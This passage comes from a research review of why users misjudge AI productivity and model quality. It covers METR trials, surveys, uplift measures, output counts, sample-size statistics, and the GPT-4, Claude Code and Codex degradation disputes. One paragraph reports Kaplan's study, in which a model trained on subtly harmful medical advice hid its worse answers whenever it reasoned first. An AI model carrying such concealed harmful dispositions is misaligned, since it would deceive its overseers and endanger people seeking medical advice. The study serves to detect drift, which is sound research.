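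In the main experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. A second sample of 1,001 people, including a few hundred from the first, did the tasks while a hidden timer ran. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

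People expected to save more than seven times as much time as they did, and the measured saving was small enough to be due to chance. They predicted their unaided times well, but tasks took about twice as long with AI as they expected, which accounts for almost all the error. The saving also varied widely between tasks. AI saved people about a minute and a half on a five-sentence product review, but they took half a minute longer with it when they had to name an Olympic medallist. On the easier version of each task, people took ten seconds longer on average with AI than alone.

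Everyone in the AI group had to prompt the chatbot at least once, even for questions they could already answer, such as which colour white and black make. This rule is less unfair to AI than it might seem, because people also use AI for easy tasks when they have a choice. In the first experiment, 498 people could choose, and they used AI for 38% of the easy tasks. People in the prediction group said they preferred AI in only 20% of their answers about those tasks. Across all tasks, the figures were 47% and 33%.

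The third experiment tested whether using AI corrects the mistake. Most of its 592 participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI or two tasks alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. A control group that began with a personality questionnaire used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference seems to come from early AI use raising later use, not from working alone lowering it.

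Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI strengthens the belief that it saves time, which leads to more use. Their experiment tested only one pass through this loop. Participants chose whether to use AI immediately after the assigned tasks, so some of the effect may be inertia. One participant said, "I used AI because it was there." Participants also didn't have weeks to find out that the chatbot was slow and stop using it.

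Unlike METR, Yu and colleagues took the predictions and the timings mostly from different people, and did not ask those who had used AI to estimate afterwards how much time it had saved. Their main result is therefore about expectations before a task, while METR also found an error in what people believed after doing the work. The tasks also differed greatly in length. A saving of a few seconds on a trivial question is a poor guide to the saving on a job that takes a week, where the time spent writing a prompt hardly matters.

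The age of GPT-4o is less of a problem than it may seem. People spent an average of 49 seconds on prompting and 38 seconds on dealing with the reply. A newer model could shorten the time spent on the reply by answering more clearly, but typing out a question about white and black paint already takes longer than just writing "grey".

### Why people might misjudge the time

One proposed explanation is that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Most of the evidence comes from an experiment by the same team with a very similar design. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had 1,237 people predict or complete short tasks. AI made no significant difference to the average completion time, but it lowered the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Time and effort were only weakly correlated, at 0.26.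 If people judge time by how hard a task felt, AI will seem faster than it is.

That would fit one of METR's developers, who said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. It would also help explain why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been getting something they valued, even if it wasn't speed. But no one has tested whether the lower effort causes the misjudgement. A test would have to change how hard the work feels while keeping the time the same. The explanation also works better for judgements made after a task than for predictions made beforehand, unless the people predicting are drawing on earlier experience with AI.

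Another explanation is that people forget the time they spend waiting for AI and checking its work. METR staff labelled recordings of developers at work, at a resolution of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter.

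These shares are too small to explain the whole error. If a developer took 119 minutes over a task and forgot all the reviewing and waiting, the task would seem to have taken about 104 minutes. That is still more than the 100 it would have taken without AI, and far more than the 80 that developers' estimates imply. To reach the 80-minute figure, developers would also have to forget much of the prompting and idle time. In the experiments with short tasks, the model replied in about three seconds, so waiting hardly mattered, but reading could matter a great deal. For one logic puzzle, people predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by almost two, mainly because GPT-4o's long answers were hard to follow.

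When asked directly, office workers seem to know that checking AI output takes time. In a survey for the software company Foxit, summarised by Slashdot, workers estimated that AI saved them 3.6 hours a week and that they spent 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing its output. By those estimates they lost 14 minutes a week, though 79% said that AI made them feel more productive. This is weak evidence, because both figures are guesses and some people may have already subtracted checking time from the first.

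Other people do some of the checking, so the person using AI doesn't notice the time it takes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 software developers. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code grew several times faster than those gains. A developer could therefore report their own time savings accurately but be wrong about how much time the team saved.

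People may also remember AI's successes better than its failures. A hard problem solved on the first try is easier to remember than 20 minutes of mediocre suggestions, and psychologists have long known that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This explanation is plausible, and Anthony's remark about magic bullets is consistent with it, but neither METR nor Yu and colleagues tested it. A study could do so by asking people to estimate the time saved after each task and again weeks later, to see whether their estimates rise.

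A simpler possibility is that people keep the opinion they started with. METR's developers lowered their estimate of the time AI saved them only from 24% to 20%. They never saw the same task done both with and without AI, so nothing in their daily work would have forced a larger change. People may also find AI's speed harder to predict than their own because they know from experience how they think, but not how a model works. The experiment with 1,237 people was based on this hypothesis, and the results fit it. Participants predicted their unaided times accurately but were almost a minute too optimistic about their times with AI. They were much less optimistic about help from a highly intelligent human, so they were not assuming that any help would be fast.

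### Satisfied users who save little time

People can like an AI tool without thinking that it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,898 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour a week. Among those who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 were neutral or dissatisfied but reported saving more than two hours.

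Users may have had good reason to be satisfied. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 of the bank's staff and heard that Copilot spared people from interrupting colleagues or searching websites for help, which they valued for its own sake. Engineers chose whether to answer the questions about Copilot, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The reported savings are also guesses about a week without Copilot, and the bank had no measured times to compare them with. The survey therefore can't establish how much time anyone saved, but it gives managers a reason not to treat a high satisfaction score as evidence of a large saving.

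## Why the missing comparison matters: speed, value and finished output

Even someone who remembered every minute accurately could give several correct answers to "how much faster am I with AI?" AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long each one takes, so the answer depends on which tasks they count. If someone spends an afternoon using AI to make an app they would never have written by hand, they have saved months compared with writing it by hand, but no time compared with not making it at all.

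### One week, three correct answers

Suppose an engineer used to spend a 40-hour week entirely on core work. With AI, the engineer spends 30 hours on core work, which now goes 1.25 times as fast, and 10 hours building dashboards that chart a project's data. The dashboards would have taken 100 hours to build by hand, but they are only as valuable as 15 hours of core work done without AI.

The core work would have taken 37.5 hours without AI, so the whole week's tasks would have taken 137.5. The *speed uplift*, which is how many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, is

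(37.5 + 100) / 40 = 137.5 / 40 ≈ 3.4.

But without AI the engineer would not have spent 100 hours on dashboards. Work of equal value would have taken 37.5 hours plus another 15 hours of core work. The *value uplift*, which is how many times more valuable the week's work is with AI than without it, is

(37.5 + 15) / 40 = 52.5 / 40 ≈ 1.3.

The engineer could also ask how much faster the old week's work would go with AI. Forty hours of core work would take 32, a speedup of 1.25 times. All three figures are correct, but an employer who hears "3.4 times" and expects 3.4 times as much useful work will be disappointed.

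METR (2026) argues that the three measures should normally come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

"New tasks" means whatever people do once they have AI, so the last measure is the speed uplift. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the two time measures as

old tasks: Σ*t*₀*x*₀ / Σ*t*₁*x*₀ and new tasks: Σ*t*₀*x*₁ / Σ*t*₁*x*₁,

where *t* is the time a task takes, *x* is how many of those tasks the person does, the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after AI, and Σ means adding up over all kinds of task.

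The order follows from what people could have done instead. With AI, the engineer could finish the old tasks early and fill the remaining time with more of the same, so the week's value should be at least 1.25 times as high. Without AI, an engineer would need 137.5 hours to do all the new tasks by hand. In that time, the engineer could choose a mix better suited to working by hand and produce at least as much value as the new tasks, so the value uplift can't exceed 3.4. The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks accordingly.

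People often misjudge how much AI helps, so the last assumption may be wrong. If the dashboards were worth only 5 hours of core work, the speed uplift would still be 3.4, but the value uplift would be 42.5 / 40, or about 1.06. The engineer would have done better to stick to core work.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them so quick. For these, speed uplift can exceed value uplift by any factor. If the dashboards would have taken 1,000 hours by hand, the speed uplift would be about 26, while the value uplift would still be 1.3. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Jobs that would have taken months now took minutes, but they think the gain in value was modest, since he had hardly bothered with such apps before. His earlier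 choice shows only that the apps were worth less to him than months of work, so they could still have been worth quite a lot.

### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

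Speed exceeded value, as in the engineer's week, but METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. It had expected many respondents to be doing things like building small websites that would have taken them 30 times as long by hand. If someone spends a tenth of the week on such a website and AI speeds up nothing else, their speed uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. Some respondents may not have distinguished speed from value.

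Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that, without AI, they would have produced about half the value. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match their later reports, but not whether either is accurate.

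Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI or had unusual views about it. METR's own staff were much more likely to respond, and their answers were the lowest of any group. Those answers may be closer to the truth if the staff had the 2025 trial in mind, but the staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer opportunities to use AI well.

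METR also examined the seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described their agents' abilities in ways that made METR suspicious. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two had not given enough detail to judge. None of the seven demonstrated a tenfold gain in value. But seven extreme answers are a poor guide to the other 342, and METR still considers it plausible that average gains are as high as those reported.

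The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This might be a better test of AI's value than what people say it does for them, but METR gives the answer little weight because the question was hypothetical, some people offered more than their whole salary, and employers receive much of the benefit of faster work.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

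Coding agents leave records that researchers can use without asking people to estimate anything. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. The researcher divided that estimate by the time staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

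The researcher calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised each person's productivity. Some of the work went to Cadillac tasks. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without AI, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The transcripts also leave out the time staff spent not using Claude Code. If someone works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, their speedup for the whole day is (16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5.

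The language model probably overestimated the time needed without AI as well. The researcher compared its estimates with 34 made by staff, and the model's were longer in most cases. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Its estimates were also for a general engineer, while staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. Several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was below the model's figure, even though self-reports are usually the evidence that needs discounting.

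The bound is soft because someone might save even more time on work outside Claude Code, though the researcher thought this unlikely for these seven people. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. An experiment that limits people to one task at a time would miss any benefit from running agents in parallel. But work done in parallel may be less valuable.

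METR makes a related objection to an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for these tasks by 80%. From this they calculated an economy-wide productivity gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. They weighted the tasks by how common each was before AI, which ought to avoid the dashboard problem. But their task categories are broad, and the fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests that people sent to Claude. A translator may get that speedup on the paragraphs they give to Claude but not on the rest of their translation work.

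### Experiments that people avoid

A randomised trial measures how long tasks take instead of relying on guesses, but it can still leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, included 57 software developers, ten of them from the first trial. They completed over 800 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI.

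METR (2026) estimated an 18% time saving for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

The estimates are probably too low. METR thinks the developers who refused to take part were the most optimistic about AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

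Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the long ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. Developers who used agents had trouble recording their time because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had AI, which a comparison of times would not measure.

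If developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to save the most time, the result is biased against AI only if their expectations are at least partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, suggests that they are. It estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The estimate also varied between developers, reaching 25% for the one who benefited most.

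TFD then estimated how much the missing work might matter. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones with the largest savings in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD calls this exercise rough. It chose the one-hour threshold partly because that produced a larger difference, and it focused on estimates rather than their uncertainty. The real figure could be higher than 20%. If the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks was right that AI could finish them in two hours, the saving on each would have been 90%, far more than this adjustment allows for.

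METR has since tried a design that gives everyone AI and leaves no choice of task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody has to work without AI, this design removes the main reason for refusing. But it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not over having no AI, and the pilot covered only one task.

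### From code to finished software

Researchers can avoid questions about time by counting what people finish, but the results depend heavily on what they count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to help identify when each developer started using AI tools. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

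| Output | With AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer who reports writing 17 times as much code could be right and still release only 30% more software. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer says developers report doing in minutes "what used to take an entire day". That may be true of writing code, but someone still has to review the changes and prepare a release, and these steps haven't sped up as much.

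Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value below 1 means that extra code is of limited use without more human effort. For a single stage in which code *C* and human effort *H* count equally, output would be

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

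If *C* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any positive weight on human effort limits the gain from more code.

This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer from a year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI to test whether simply adopting a new tool would produce a similar pattern.

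They also found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

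*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers some of that internal work. It uses data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, collected by Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams. The study compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, assuming that their output would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tools.

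To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the issues and larger projects that firms marked as complete. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were completing larger issues, which a count would miss, and found no change in how long the issues should take an engineer. They found a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

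Neither study shows that individual developers are wrong about their speed. An engineer could build dashboards that add thousands of lines of code without leading to a release or completing anything the firm had planned. Those dashboards might still be useful, so counts of finished work can miss real value. But such counts are closer than lines of code to what an employer pays for, and in both studies the gains were smaller for measures closer to finished software.

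Developers may not notice how their own work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code but deleted much more, and switched between contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 developers who used AI reported higher productivity but little change in how they worked. The logs and the survey cover different people, so they can't show that any particular developer was mistaken. But someone who notices the new code and forgets the deleted code will overestimate their gains.

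### Reported gains against measured gains

Surveys can also disagree with each other. In an annual survey of developers by the software company Atlassian, the share who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

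This would mean that AI is saving people less time only if both surveys asked similar people the same question. Atlassian (2025) got the 68% by surveying 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and it asked about the whole working week, not just coding. A narrower question or a different mix of jobs could lower the figure even if people worked the same way. After two years with AI, some people may also compare this year's tools with last year's instead of with working without AI.

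Atlassian's earlier figures also changed abruptly. In 2024 only 38% of developers said AI saved them any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, and a year later 99% did. The tools improved throughout this period, so it is hard to see why real savings would rise sharply and then fall. Managers reported similar savings in 2025, according to Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), which made that year's figure seem more trustworthy, but they may have been repeating what their teams told them. The fall to 26% is weak evidence that AI saves less time than it did, and better evidence that this kind of question gets unstable answers.

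Reviews of many studies find that reported gains are more favourable than measured ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) classified 167 results on AI coding assistants and productivity by whether they came from people's perceptions or from objective measures.

| Type of result | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
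| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Some of the difference may come from how surveys are worded. Someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. Wittig and colleagues warn that such questions can hide harm. They treat their comparison as exploratory because some papers contributed several results. The table also counts only the direction of each effect, so it can't show how much people exaggerate. Over half the objective results were positive too.

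*Vibe Coding* finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the largest self-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. It also argues that effects shrink as studies become broader. An early trial by GitHub found that developers finished a two-hour exercise 55% faster with AI, while a later experiment at three organisations found that developers using it completed 26% more tasks a week. These studies used different tools, people and measures, so we can't attribute the whole decline to better measurement.

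The review also wrongly describes the result for returning developers in METR's second experiment as essentially unchanged. The estimate had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving, so the measured evidence is more favourable to AI than the review suggests. The review explains the conflicting results by saying that AI helps with new code but helps less, or does harm, in mature projects. METR's second experiment gives this little support, because the newly recruited developers included people working on newer and smaller projects, yet their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. METR's confidence intervals are wide, though, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

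Nobody knows how large the gap between reported and measured gains is today. METR says its 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that collected both reported and measured figures from the same people for the same quantity. Most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so better tools, rather than exaggeration, may explain some of the difference between their results.

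## Users' impressions that one model is better or has got worse

Anyone can compare two models by giving them the same work, even though nobody can see how that work would have gone without AI. Most people who say a new model beats the old one haven't given both the same work. They formed their opinion after using one model for months and then switching. People who say a company has made its model worse usually have even less evidence, because they are comparing the model with their memory of it.

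### What else changes along with the model

A software developer who moves to a new model may start with the tasks the old one failed. Suppose the two models are equally good, and each succeeds on 80% of attempts at any task. The new model will then solve 80% of the old one's failures, which makes it look much better. If the developer instead tests it only on tasks the old model solved, it will fail 20% of them and look worse.

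Prompts can favour the old model or the new one. People spend months finding wordings that suit the model they have, and those may not suit its successor. The harness and settings often change at the same time, and a setting can hide or reveal a change in the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on subtly harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training material was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Two users with different settings could therefore both describe such a model accurately and still disagree about whether it had changed.

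Expectations also affect what users notice. After reading about a launch, they may look for signs of brilliance, and after reading complaints, they may notice mistakes they would have ignored a month earlier.

Even if all of these stay the same, some users will see what looks like a convincing decline by chance. Suppose 100,000 people each give an unchanged model ten tasks a week, and it succeeds on 80% of attempts. In any week, about 8% of them, or 8,000 people, will get at least three fewer successes than the week before, and could truthfully post that the model did much better on their tasks last week.

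### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose one model succeeds in 80% of tasks and another in 85%. That gap would matter to a user who relies on them all day, but a short test doesn't reliably reveal it. The table illustrates this for the case where each model gets its own independent set of tasks.

| Tasks per model | Worse model ahead | Tie | Better model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 23% | 50% |
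| 100 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| 900 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.7% |

With ten tasks each, the better model wins only half the time. Coming out ahead is also a low bar, since two equal models will often differ by a few tasks. The usual statistical standard is to accept a difference only if equal models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the number of tasks per model must be about

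*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For success rates of 80% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or roughly 900 tasks. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks, because the formula squares the gap.

Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed. Tasks vary in difficulty, and with separate sets one model may happen to get easier ones. With shared tasks, only those where one model succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose the better model alone succeeds on 8% of tasks and the worse model alone on 3%, while on the other 89% they both succeed or both fail. The gap is still five points, but about 340 shared tasks are now enough to detect it. Sharing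 tasks helps because two models usually find many of the same tasks hard, and it would not help if their successes were unrelated. Kaplan cites work by Wang (2025) showing that paired comparison can be several times more powerful.

Kaplan also begins by comparing a model with itself, which informal comparisons almost never do. Two samples from the same model should not differ on average, so the differences that do appear show how much noise to expect. Kaplan writes six versions of each question but treats them as one unit in the statistics, because a model that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. For the same reason, a user who rewords one puzzle ten times hasn't set ten independent tasks.

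### Whether GPT-4 declined in 2023

In mid-2023, many enthusiasts believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release that March. Some thought that OpenAI had lowered its quality to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Then came a study that seemed to vindicate the complaints. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of the model. These are some of the results in their revised paper of October 2023:

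| GPT-4's success at | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing correct code, ignoring text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Answering medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering multi-step questions through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The website that checked the answers could not run code with those marks, so it rejected programs that were otherwise correct. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. The large gain on multi-step questions also came partly from formatting. In March, GPT-4 had often failed to use the format that the agent software expected, so the software threw away correct answers.

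The main dispute was over the arithmetic result. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". With only primes in the test, this change in guessing habits had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

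Chen and colleagues added composite numbers in their revision and still found a large drop in accuracy. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% when half of them are composite. The March version did much better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so more than half would have been even and easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have done well on the easy numbers but no better than guessing on the hard ones.

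Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (what a model can do given the right prompt) from behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They argued that fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, had changed GPT-4's behaviour, and that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. The evidence on code supports them. The evidence on primes is less clear, since the June version did not follow the instruction to work step by step and answered in about four characters, compared with 638 in March. It might still have done the work with a different prompt, but a test with one kind of prompt can't show whether it could.

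Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in a model's behaviour can break a user's working method as thoroughly as a loss of ability can. When Chen and colleagues put opinion questions to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, 27% of its answers changed between March and June, while running the same version twice changed only 2.8% or 7.0%. Users who said in 2023 that something had changed were right, though "worse" was too simple a description. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

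### Complaints that led to real faults

Two years later, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers, and this time the company found faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blamed three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% at its peak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports the 16% figure. The other two bugs interfered with how the servers chose tokens, and one could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

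About 30% of Claude Code's users at the time had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Someone whose request went there was likely to have the next ones go there too, so some people had a terrible week while most noticed nothing. An outsider would have seen sincere people contradicting each other, which could also have happened by chance. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users were right that quality had fallen, but Anthropic denied the popular theory that it was quietly saving money at busy times, saying it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

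OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. Complaints had grown around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI saw no sign of trouble in its own use or its main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company gave a team of engineers a week to think of possible causes and test them one by one. They found no single large fault, but they did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Results also got worse when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to make room for more, and this was happening in more sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools, which OpenAI advises against. Some of the decline may therefore have come from people asking more of the same product.

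OpenAI's search missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure that shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The user reported the fault on 8 January 2026 with a cause, benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed within about a day. But this fault can't explain the complaints that began in September, before it existed.

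Complaint threads are hard to use because they mix different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some people report that Codex hangs, one asks whether there is an outage, and others agree. A frozen program, a slow server and a worse answer need different fixes, and someone who replies "same issue" may have a different problem from the person they are agreeing with.

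The largest dispute of 2026 concerned Claude Code. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, reported that it had become unusable for complex engineering since updates in February, and supported this with logs of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The report drew over 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in the product:

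| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Less thinking before answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of its messages | Worse coding |

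The users had described the symptoms well. They said that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose tools oddly, which all fit the bug that deleted its reasoning. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused. At first the company could not reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff.

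Users were less reliable about the cause. The model had not changed, and developers who used it directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The faults were in the harness, as Willison (2026) put it. Anthropic's earliest change came on 4 March, after the February updates that Laurenzo blamed. Either Laurenzo's date was wrong or the logs had recorded a problem that Anthropic's explanation leaves out, and readers can't tell which from the company's account alone.

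Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The bug was unintentional, but the company chose to lower the default reasoning effort, knowing from its own tests that this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. It announced the change in the product, and most users kept the new default. Users who suspected that Anthropic had deliberately traded quality for lower cost or higher speed were therefore partly right.

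The length limit shows how little one person can detect. Weeks of testing had found no harm from it, and only a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, then by the earlier formula a user would need to try about 2,900 separate tasks with each version to detect the drop reliably, which nobody does in the four days the instruction lasted. Users may have met worse effects than the evaluation captured, but anyone who was sure of a decline of that size after an afternoon's work was mostly guessing.

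### Vibe checks and personal test prompts

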